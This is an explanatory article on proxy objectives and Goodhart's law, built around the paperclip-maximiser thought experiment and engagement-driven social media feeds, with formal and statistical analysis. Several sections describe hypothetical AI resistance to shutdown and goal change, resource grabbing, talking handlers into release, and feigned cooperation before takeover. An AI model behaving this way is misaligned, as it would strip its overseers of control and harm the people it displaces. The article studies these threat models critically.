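# Proxy objectives that damage wider human values: the paperclip maximiser and engagement-driven feeds

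## What is a proxy objective?

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable stand-in for something that people want but cannot easily measure. Social scientists were describing what goes wrong when people pursue a proxy too hard by the 1950s, and the two laws that now sum up the problem, Goodhart's and Campbell's, date from the 1970s. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later took up the subject because they build software that raises whatever number its designers give it. They often discuss two examples. The first is an imaginary machine of superhuman ability whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ruins everything else in the process. The second is the social media feed, which platforms can arrange to collect as many clicks, comments and minutes of viewing as possible. In both cases, the worry is that a system may do very well by a narrow measure while damaging things people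 value that the measure leaves out.

### A school and its test scores

Suppose a town wants its school to teach children to read well, handle numbers and think for themselves. This is the town's true goal, meaning what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The town cannot observe understanding directly, so every summer it looks at the average mark on a standard test. The average mark is a proxy for the true goal. Once the town tells the headteacher to raise the mark, it also becomes the school's objective. An objective is whatever a person, organisation or machine is trying to bring about. In software, it is usually a formula that gives each possible outcome a score.

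For a while this may work. Children who read well tend to score well, so better teaching raises the mark. But the school can also raise it by cutting music and history, which the test does not cover, by drilling pupils on past papers, or by suggesting that the weakest stay at home on test day. How far the school goes depends on the optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for states of the world that score well on its objective. A town that glances at the marks once a year applies very little pressure, but it would apply much more if it tied the headteacher's salary to them.

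Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, put the same set-up into symbols. Let *s* be a possible state of the school, *G(s)* the value of that state by the true goal, and *M(s)* its score on the proxy. The person in charge cannot see *G*, so they accept only states where *M(s)* is at least some threshold *c*. Raising *c* is one simple way to apply more pressure. When *c* is low, many ordinary, well-run schools pass. As *c* rises, only states with extraordinary marks remain, and the rule does not require *G* to be high in them.

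In an American experiment in Texarkana, private contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score improved. The contractors were found to be teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. The social psychologist Donald Campbell, who described the episode in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), noted that they could defend themselves by pointing out that their contract defined the goal as better scores on that one test, which they had delivered. Most people still thought it a scandal, which is good evidence that the contract did not specify what the town wanted.

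This is an example of proxy failure, in which raising the proxy stops helping the true goal or starts to harm it. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) proposed the term in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* as a common label for similar problems in economics, neuroscience and ecology. They also point out that the failure is often only partial. Pupils who spend a term on past papers probably learn some arithmetic, and a town that abandoned its test might end up with a worse school without being able to tell.

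### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law, the best-known statement of the problem, began as a joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks started to set targets for the money supply to help control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that some breakdown was to be expected after the oil shock and the jump in inflation. But he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that governments had chosen as targets.

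Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that this agreed with "Goodhart's Law": "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities try to use it as a means of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, traces the first reference to the law to his paper *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*. He later called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, but he suggested why it might be true. People who are subject to a target have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities who set the target have an incentive to ignore this because they want to announce a success.

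The version most people quote today came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was writing about the growth of auditing in British universities, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), and FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that the sentence referred to examination performance. She was following an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin, according to a web page on the law's history kept by the Cambridge academic McIntyre (2000).

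Campbell reached a similar conclusion, known as Campbell's law, from studying social programmes. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference. According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), Campbell noted the problem before Goodhart, and the two reached it independently.

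These sentences make different claims. Goodhart's is about prediction: a pattern in past data stops holding once someone relies on it for control, which could happen without leaving anybody worse off. Strathern's is also about how informative the measure remains. Campbell's also describes damage to the activity itself, and most of his examples concern that damage. Some American police departments, for instance, were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. According to Campbell's paper, reprinted in 2011, a burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some that he had not committed. This made the published rate less informative, which is Goodhart's point, but it also meant that courts were giving lighter sentences in return for false confessions.

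Campbell's other well-known example comes from Soviet industry, and it suggests that swapping one crude measure for another may not help. Nail factories made the largest nails when planners judged them by the weight of their output, and the smallest when planners counted nails. When planners used money value instead, factories kept to a single product to avoid stopping to retool. Each measure had been a fair summary of productivity before it became the official goal.

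The early evidence supports only the cautious version of the laws, that proxies tend to fail when they become targets. Whether a particular proxy fails, and how badly, has to be checked case by case. Campbell called his own evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and thought that some figures, such as the American cost-of-living index, had held up fairly well. He also expected that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, though he cited another writer who doubted it. Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend to" collapse. Strathern's slogan drops that qualification, as does the wording common among people who worry about advanced AI. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on a forum where much of that discussion takes place, says that a proxy will cease to be a good one when it becomes the target of optimisation pressure.

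### The paperclip machine and the feed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper about superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He argued that such a machine need not have human-like motives. Its sole goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In his example, the machine converts the Earth, and then growing stretches of space, into paperclip factories. Nobody has built a machine like this, but the example is useful for considering what happens when optimisation pressure is practically unlimited and the objective leaves out everything else people care about. Paperclips suit this purpose because they are dull, whereas a machine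 trying to win a war would also raise readers' fears about war.

Feeds, by contrast, are ordinary commercial products. A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, and on social media its output is the feed. Engagement is users' recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching. Under engagement ranking, the software predicts how much engagement each post would get from a particular person and puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. Engagement is an attractive proxy because platforms can record it automatically and in large quantities, whereas asking users whether their time on the feed was worthwhile is slow, and most would not answer. It is less clear what engagement is a proxy for than it was in the school example. A user might say it should track what is worth reading, and a shareholder might say revenue.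 People who never use the app may also care about its effect on elections.

### Three ways a narrow objective can do harm

These cases have three possible explanations. One is that the machine was given the wrong target. The other two call for different remedies.

**The designers chose a poor measure.** AI researchers call this outer misalignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term, and defines the outer alignment problem as closing the gap between the objective that programmers specify and the goal they had in mind. The town with its test and the Soviet planners both made this kind of mistake. The system does what its objective requires, but the people who wrote the objective are unhappy with the result. The obvious thing to try is a better objective.

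**Training produced a different aim.** Programmers give a modern AI system an objective rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and a training procedure adjusts the system until it scores well. Several different aims can earn the same score in training, so the system may end up with one that nobody intended. This is called inner misalignment. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which a program learns to find its way through mazes, earning a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so a program that heads for doors earns the same reward as one that heads for red things, and the trainers cannot tell from the score which one they have. The difference appears only in a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, where the second program competently finds its way to a red object instead of a door.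 More varied training mazes might have prevented this, but a better reward formula would not obviously have helped, because the formula was already right.

(Hubinger and colleagues define the inner problem narrowly, for trained systems that themselves search through options for ones that score well on some internal objective. In looser use the term covers any trained system that has picked up an aim other than the one its trainers specified.)

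**The measure serves its owner but harms other people.** In this case, the operator would find no fault with the system's objective or training. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, in which it also takes into account everybody else it affects. The gap between the two consists of what economists call externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated. The standard example is a factory that makes good, cheap steel but pollutes the river downstream, where the owner has no technical fault to repair. Korinek and Balwit conclude that solving such problems depends more on governance, through laws, social norms and markets, than on better engineering.

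Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with a developer named Mark, who builds a recommender system to maximise engagement and thereby increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark is dismayed because he picked too narrow a goal and got a side effect he did not want. They count this as a failure of direct alignment. In the other, Mark learns of the polarisation and carries on, which they count as a failure of social alignment. The software and its effects are the same in both versions, so nobody could tell which failure occurred by inspecting the code. Mark's attitude still matters in practice, because a dismayed Mark would welcome a better measure, while the Mark who carries on would need some outside reason to adopt one.

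The paperclip maximiser is also hard to classify. Bostrom distinguished creators who build a superintelligence to serve only themselves from well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing its goals, and he gave the paperclips as an example of that mistake. Many readers have taken the story as one of outer misalignment, in which people give the machine the goal of making paperclips and it pursues that goal. But LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits the first mention of the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since said that the intended lesson was inner misalignment. In his version, people try to give the machine some other goal, but after training it pursues one that looks arbitrary to them.

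So the two cases may involve different faults. If platforms adopted engagement because they believed it tracked what users value, the feed has the same fault as the school. If they adopted it because it makes money, which it does, the feed is less like a machine that escapes its makers' intentions and may be closer to the steel mill. A feed could also have both faults, since a company can misjudge its users and harm strangers at the same time.

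## Would a capable machine told to make paperclips destroy what people value?

Bostrom's 2003 paper uses the paperclip example in two places. In a list of ways a superintelligence would differ from other technologies, the example shows only that a very capable mind could have a goal no human would share, and Bostrom does not explain how the machine came to have that goal. In a discussion of whether to hurry or delay the technology, the paperclips result from a mistake by well-meaning programmers. The same passage describes a subtler failure, a "false utopia" that people today might judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

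It is unclear who thought of the example first. On 11 March 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned an AI devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, in a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology. This seems to be the earliest dated mention that anyone has found, but Bostrom may have written his paper before it, since conference papers usually take months to appear. The paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works but credits nobody for the paperclips. Online sources give different accounts. A contributor to the online discussion *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* found Wikipedia crediting Bostrom and a forum comment crediting Yudkowsky's message. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credited Bostrom. Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* mentioned conversations between the two men until someone replaced that with a mention of Yudkowsky's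 message.

### Two versions of the story

Yudkowsky meant the story to be about an arbitrary aim left behind by training. In October 2022, he complained on Twitter that the popular lesson about a foolish instruction is "false and not valuable". In his version, the most efficient way to satisfy the machine's aim happens to be making enormous numbers of tiny molecular shapes, a little like paperclips. LessWrong now calls the machine a "squiggle maximizer".

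Some people doubt that the popular version is worth telling. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's complaint pointed out that nobody will actually build a paperclip maximiser, and worried that people who rightly dismiss the literal story may also dismiss the wider risk.

### The argument in five premises

Both versions lead to a machine with a worthless goal and great ability, and from there the argument is the same.

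1. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the machine pursues for itself and not as a step towards something else.
2. There is no number of paperclips at which the machine has enough.
3. For most final goals, including this one, it helps to have more resources, to keep running and to keep the same goal.
4. The machine is powerful enough to get these things even if people try to stop it.
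5. Nothing in its goal gives any weight to people or to what they value.

The machine therefore takes the land, metal and energy that people depend on, and eventually uses people themselves as material. It need not be hostile to them. LessWrong's entry repeats the line "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

If a machine met all five conditions, it is hard to see how the outcome would be good. Most disagreement is about whether anyone is likely to build such a machine and whether AI systems with more sensible goals would be dangerous for the same reasons.

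### Can something so clever have such a stupid goal?

The premise about intelligence and goals is called the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that a machine could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Someone with that skill can work out how to cure malaria or how to corner the market in paperclips, and having it does not incline them towards either goal.

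He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a highly intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which goals are possible, and does not imply that they are all equally likely. A machine trained for a particular task may well be more likely to end up wanting to do that task than something random. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, calls this a fair concern but sets it aside for the sake of argument. Even among sceptics, the thesis has support in its modest form. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), answering a list of such premises from Yudkowsky, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

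Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might fail to see that a human life is worth more than paperclips, though many people feel that anything so clever would see it. He accepts that a fully rational being may see it. But even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them will act on them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever else it takes to understand them. This is partly a matter of definition, since Bostrom leaves moral insight out of what he means by intelligence. The definition seems reasonable here because planning is the ability that would make the machine dangerous.

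The philosopher Steve Petersen raises a more interesting objection in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). The goal "maximise paperclips" leaves a great deal open, such as whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, paperclips in a computer simulation, or paperclips nobody can ever use because all the paper and all the people have gone into making more. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out what its goal is. Petersen thinks it could only do this by looking for the most coherent overall account of its aims and beliefs.

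He then argues that coherence would lead the machine towards ethics. A machine that plans ahead must treat its future selves as partners in the same project. Software that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, so the project includes its descendants too. By the same reasoning, it includes the machine's predecessors, among them its human designers. The machine can guess why they wanted paperclips, and this would steer it towards making useful ones. Since the designers belong to longer chains of human projects, the machine would end up reconciling everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less ethical reasoning.

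The argument is weakest where it moves from a machine's successors back to its designers. A machine has a practical reason to care what its successors will do, because they will help or hinder its present goal, but it has no such reason to care what its designers hoped for. It could treat their hopes as just a fact about its past. Humans know that evolution shaped them to have children, and many use contraception without feeling incoherent. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also concedes that the argument fails, and that "we would still be in serious trouble", if a goal is simple enough to specify completely, such as a particular shape in a particular alloy to a given tolerance.

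### Would it understand what people meant?

A capable machine would know that whoever asked for paperclips did not want the Earth turned into them. Bostrom's 2003 paper proposes using this kind of understanding by having a superintelligence work out the real intention behind a request. But this only helps if the machine already has the goal of carrying out people's intentions. A tax lawyer may know exactly what Parliament meant by a rule and still use the loophole, because the client is paying for a lower tax bill. Similarly, a machine whose final goal is the number of paperclips could describe exactly what its programmers intended and still carry on making paperclips.

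Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a better version of the objection. He argues that foolish goals are a serious danger if programmers have to write the goal as a simple formula, but that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and take account of much that a request leaves unsaid. He tried this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine asked to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he says was far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It proposed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and gave the obvious moral reasons.

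This is a good reason to doubt the version of the story in which the machine follows a foolish instruction. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's version, in which the machine's aim comes from training rather than from the wording of a request. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what it would do in the middle of a long task, and experiments on trained systems carrying out tasks are better evidence.

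### Exactly one million paperclips

Bostrom concluded that a machine might never stop even if it were told to make a fixed number of paperclips, which is the obvious precaution. He discussed a goal of 32 paperclips in 2012 and one of a million in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Suppose the machine maximises expected utility. It gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability that the action produces that outcome, then adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. It takes the action with the highest total. Let the utility be 1 if there are exactly one million good paperclips and 0 otherwise. An action's expected utility is then the probability that it results in exactly one million good paperclips.

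After the first production run, the machine might put its probability of success at 0.999, since it could have miscounted or let some faulty clips through. Suppose each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of error. One recount raises the probability to 0.9999 and another raises it to 0.99999. After *n* recounts the chance of failure is 0.001 × 0.1ⁿ, which never reaches zero, so another recount always improves the odds. If recounting has no downside for the machine, it will keep going, and it will have a use for better instruments, more computers and stronger defences around the pile.

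This argument assumes that recounting carries no penalty. Suppose the objective also subtracts one billionth for each recount. The sixth recount adds nine billionths to the probability of success and is worth doing, but the seventh adds only nine-tenths of a billionth, so the machine stops after six. A deadline can have a similar effect. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and which would be acting irrationally if it stopped to hoard resources on the way.

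Capping the number of paperclips does not limit the effort a machine puts into making sure it has made them, so a careful designer would need to limit both. Any penalty for using resources also has to cover the right ones, because a machine penalised for using electricity but not land may still take the land. The designer could instead have the machine accept any plan with, say, a 99% chance of success. This would let it stop trying to become more certain, but a drastic plan could also pass that test, and the rule gives the machine no reason to prefer a mild one.

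### Real AI systems are not utility maximisers

Nobody gives a language model a table of utilities to maximise, and it is not obvious that future systems will behave as if they had one. Some researchers have argued that they will, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. If a machine preferred steel paperclips to brass ones, brass to plastic, and plastic to steel, a trader could charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until it ran out of money.

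Harris's *Summary*, a short guide to work by the philosopher Adam Bales, breaks the argument into three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Bales concludes that the argument fails. Bostrom had already made part of the case against it in 2012, when he noted that an agent which does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and may save itself effort. The third claim is also a problem because almost any behaviour could maximise something, so predicting what an agent will do is easier if people know what it is maximising.

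But a machine could do a lot of damage without being a perfect maximiser. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, expects people to build systems that pursue goals more and more independently, because a system that can carry out a complicated plan can replace human labour. Such a system might be dangerous if it pursued a bad goal persistently, even if a trader could cheat it out of a few pennies. The endless recounting becomes less convincing, because it depended on the machine chasing ever smaller gains in probability, which an imperfect maximiser might ignore.

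### Resources, survival and an unchanged goal

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that a few such goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists surviving, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Each would help the paperclip machine. For example, it would make no more paperclips if someone switched it off, and fewer if someone changed its goal to making staples.

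The claim about keeping the same goal is the most surprising of these, and philosophers have challenged it on several grounds. Bostrom reasons that an agent judges its options by its current goal, so changing that goal will usually look like a bad move. He allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises and let others inspect this goal, so that they would be willing to make deals with it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) go much further, suggesting that AIs in a highly competitive world might converge on nearly the same goals, the ones that work best in bargaining. That would also be a problem for orthogonality, since a machine's intelligence would then influence its goals.

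Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that drops a goal cannot afterwards be failing to pursue a goal it has. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but it gives a paperclip maximiser no reason to drop its goal. A machine that compares its options by the expected number of paperclips will still rank dropping the goal low.

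A more general difficulty is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he will not try to become one, because the time and the risk of failure matter more to him than the money. Thorstad similarly says that he could use the money from robbing a bank, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe because power is useful must also show that AI systems would want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

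Thorstad's objection has little force against the paperclip maximiser. His scruples keep him from robbing a bank, but the thought experiment describes a machine with no scruples. The objection matters when people use the paperclip maximiser as a model for AI systems in general, which might have many goals, including preserving some of the things a catastrophe would destroy.

### How much do the formal results prove?

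Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with almost any goal would seek power. The best-known results are theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. To illustrate the idea, suppose a machine can either shut down for good or enter a room and stay in either of two places there. The three possible endings get rewards of 1, 2 and 3, one each. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of the six possible assignments. In the other four, the machine does better by staying on.

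The theorems generalise this to any environment with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

(1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the step before. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent already has, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

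"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if the possible futures from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Under some further conditions, moving towards the first state also tends to be the best action. In the paper's models, shutdown is a state with a single future, so most shufflings favour avoiding it.

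Thorstad's strongest objection to this is that the result depends on how shutdown is represented. If the small example had ten harmless states in which the machine counts sheep for ever, instead of a single shutdown state, there would be twelve possible endings, and the highest reward would fall on a harmless one in ten-twelfths of the possible arrangements. The same argument would then suggest that most machines would end up counting sheep. One might reply that a sensible machine would regard the ten states as much the same, but then it is hard to see why the original count, with one state for shutdown and two for the room, should be evidence of what real machines would do.

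He also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so the fact that most shufflings of those rewards would make it avoid shutdown is worrying only if training could easily have produced those shufflings instead. He adds that avoiding shutdown does not amount to taking over. Turner and colleagues only conjectured, from their results, that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

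Gallow imagined a superintelligence with desires drawn at random and asked which of its *n* options, if any, it would have a better than 1-in-*n* chance of choosing. He found that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires and having more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He argues that having more choices later is different from having power, although the two may coincide in some decisions.

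These findings also assume that how much the machine values one possible world tells us nothing about how much it values any other. Most goals people can imagine don't fit this assumption. A machine that values a world with a billion paperclips will presumably also value one with a billion and one. Gallow has replied that he chose the most natural way of spreading the probabilities, and that anyone who objects should propose a better one. This seems fair, but nobody knows how to draw a realistic goal at random, which is awkward for both sides.

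Tarsney's conclusion falls between the two camps. He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but he shows that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether a steelworks or a newspaper gives its owner more power depends on whether the owner wants paperclips or votes. This difficulty largely disappears when one option is absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent with that could bring about almost any outcome. The prediction that an agent will seek power is therefore most useful when the agent has a good chance of taking over, and much less useful when it must choose between modest advantages.

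### Would it be strong enough?

The original argument assumes an agent of the first sort. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the first superintelligence might well have no rivals and could thwart any attempt to interfere with it. He thought it might persuade its handlers to let it out even if it ran on an isolated computer with only a text connection to the outside world. LessWrong's entry adds that a sudden leap in intelligence may not be necessary, because in a heavily automated society a machine might be able to take control with a fairly narrow trick.

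He is more guarded in his 2012 paper. An agent benefits from expanding when its technology lets it easily reach new resources and turn them into something useful. It may not benefit if it lacks that technology or competes with others of similar strength, and it might then do better by cooperating with people. But he warns against taking comfort from this, because the agent would cooperate only as long as doing so served its goal. A machine that calculates digits of pi could cooperate with people for years, then turn against them once it expected to get more digits that way.

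This premise is a forecast about technology and how people will guard against it, and philosophy can do little to settle it. But the argument depends heavily on it, because if people can still switch the machine off, someone will do so once there are far too many paperclips.

### Does nothing protect people?

The last premise seems safe for a machine that cares only about paperclips, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Being nicer than Clippy* that it combines two fears. One is that the machine will kill everyone, and the other is that it will use the future for something worthless. He imagines law-abiding, friendly humans who spend all their own money on paperclips and stack them neatly in their garages. Their neighbours might think this a waste, but hardly anyone would call it a threat.

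The machine is deadly because it has no respect for what belongs to others, including their bodies. Carlsmith notes that a strict utilitarian with unlimited power would have the same problem, because human beings are not the most efficient way to turn matter into pleasure. Most people, by contrast, give some weight to what others want, even when they think those wants are silly. An AI system with even a little of this attitude might leave people alone while pursuing aims that people found pointless. Yudkowsky thinks that such niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and will not appear in AI by default in any form people would like. Carlsmith grants that he may be right, but this is a claim about how AI systems will turn out, and it is a premise of the paperclip story.

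The same problem arises when the goal is nearly right. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so that a future which preserved almost everything people care about but left out, say, boredom might be worth nothing. Another essay by Carlsmith, *An even deeper atheism*, reconstructs the reasoning. Two sets of values may agree closely across the situations people normally meet, but a powerful optimiser searches far beyond those situations for whatever scores highest on its own values, and there the two sets may diverge. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the values would diverge. Mathematicians have studied that question separately.

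Carlsmith also notices that the reasoning applies to people as well as machines. Some utilitarians want as much happiness as possible and others want as little suffering as possible. The two groups get along well enough and support many of the same charities, but if either had total control of the universe, the result might horrify the other. Some of Carlsmith's own friends would be content with a future spent in machines that provide perfect experiences, which Yudkowsky thinks would destroy everything of value. By that standard, they are paperclip maximisers too. They don't seem frightening, presumably because none of them is about to gain that much control.

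## Why does a good measure stop tracking the goal?

People choose a proxy because it has tracked the true goal in the cases they have seen. Carlsmith's essay left open why two standards that agree in ordinary cases should diverge when a system searches for extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways the link between a proxy and its goal can break, all of which could affect a feed. Researchers still use their list, for instance in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026).

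### Four mechanisms

Regressional failure arises because practical measures are inexact. Anyone who picks high scores is picking partly for merit and partly for whatever else raises the score. Suppose a feed ranks posts by how long they stay on screen, as a measure of how much people like them. The top posts will include many good ones, along with a few that were on screen when someone stepped away. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

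Extremal failure happens when a system pushes into a range where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among people who use an app for between ten minutes and an hour a day, longer use may well go with more enjoyment. Someone who uses it for nine hours may be lonely or unable to sleep. The designers' formula may always have been too simple, with an error too small to notice in the ordinary range. Or the relationship itself may change at some point, as when a wind gauge starts to read low in wind stronger than it was designed for.

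Causal failure happens when an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. If viewers have to press play, their watch time indicates something about their interest. If the platform starts every video automatically, watch time goes up without any increase in interest. This can happen even if the platform understood the original relationship. Similarly, someone who plans a wind farm from past wind speeds can overestimate the wind, because enough windmills will slow it.

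Adversarial failure requires other people with their own aims. Once publishers learn that a feed promotes posts with many comments, some may put a deliberate mistake in the headline so that readers rush to correct it. Paying people according to the measure can have the same effect. The usual example is a story about British officials in colonial India who offered money for dead cobras and found that people were breeding cobras for the money. Manheim and Garrabrant suspect that the story may not be true.

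The mechanisms often occur together but need different fixes. More data might show that a formula is too simple, but it would not stop a publisher from planting mistakes.

### Half of a high score

Some simple statistics show how much harm selection can do by itself. Let *G* be what a post is really worth to a reader, *E* the error in the platform's measure, and *M* the measured score:

M = G + E

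Suppose that *G* and *E* are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. Suppose also that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with about two-thirds of values between −1 and 1. Since *G* and *E* vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any high score, so a post that scores 4 is worth 2 on average.

If the platform could rank 1,000 posts by *G*, the top post would be worth about 3.2 on average. But it can rank them only by *M*, which is more spread out, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The top post then has an average *M* of about 4.6, but its average *G* is only half that, 2.3. A post picked at random would be worth 0 on average, so ranking by *M* still gives the reader about 70% of the possible gain.

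Searching harder continues to help. If the platform chooses from a million posts, the one it picks is worth about 3.4, compared with 4.9 if it could see *G*. But *M* becomes a poorer guide to which of the top posts are best, because their scores are close together while their true worth still varies a lot. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation between *M* and *G* among the top scorers falls to zero in this case, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call such cases benign because the goal keeps rising even as the measure becomes less informative.

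### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, but much more common than in a bell curve, where they almost never happen. A feed's errors might be heavy-tailed if, for example, most posts' scores were roughly right but a few posts had thousands of clicks from fake accounts.

A post with a score of 10 might be very good with a large error (*G* = 5, *E* = 5) or mediocre with a huge error (*G* = 0, *E* = 10). If both quantities are normal, the first explanation is about 70 billion times as likely, because two large deviations are far more likely than one twice as large. If *G* is still normal but large errors follow a power law, with the probability density of an error of size *x* proportional to *x*^(−3.5), doubling an error makes it only about 11 times rarer. The mediocre post is then more than 20,000 times as likely as the good one, so the highest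 scores are almost entirely error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They get the weak form when *G* lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a thinner tail than a power law. Once the cutoff for selecting posts is high enough, raising it further removes good and bad posts in equal proportion, so the average *G* of the remaining posts stops improving.

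They get the strong form when they replace the exponential errors with power-law ones. If a post needs an error of at least *x* to pass, its error will on average exceed *x* by an amount proportional to *x*. With the exponent of 3.5 used above, that amount is two-thirds of *x*. Suppose the threshold is 10. An excellent post with *G* = 1 needs an error of at least 9, and such posts score 16 on average if they pass. A worthless post with *G* = 0 needs an error of at least 10, and such posts score 16.7 on average if they pass. Among the posts that pass, the worse ones now tend to have higher scores, so a stricter threshold removes more of the good ones. As selection tightens, the average *G* first rises, then drops sharply and eventually returns to its value without selection.

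El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from this. Let ρ be the correlation between *M* and *G* before any selection. When errors have thick tails, selecting a smaller share of top-scoring candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, which is high for most social science, that share is about half. With 0.99 it is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

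The rule is too pessimistic for some heavy-tailed goals. In one of the paper's examples, where *G* also follows a power law, the trouble begins only when selection reaches about one in four million, whereas the rule of thumb gives one in 256. If *G* has a thicker tail than the errors, so that extreme worth is more common than extreme error, *M* becomes an excellent guide among the highest scores. For example, if a few posts in a feed are a thousand times better than the rest and the errors are modest, the feed should pick the posts with the highest scores.

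### When the worst posts get the biggest errors

All these results assume that errors do not depend on how good a post is. Under this assumption, a better post needs a smaller error to reach any threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass, and the posts that pass cannot be worse on average than posts picked at random. Even under the strong law, only the gains from moderate selection are lost. A ranking can leave readers worse off than no ranking only if the errors depend on how good the posts are.

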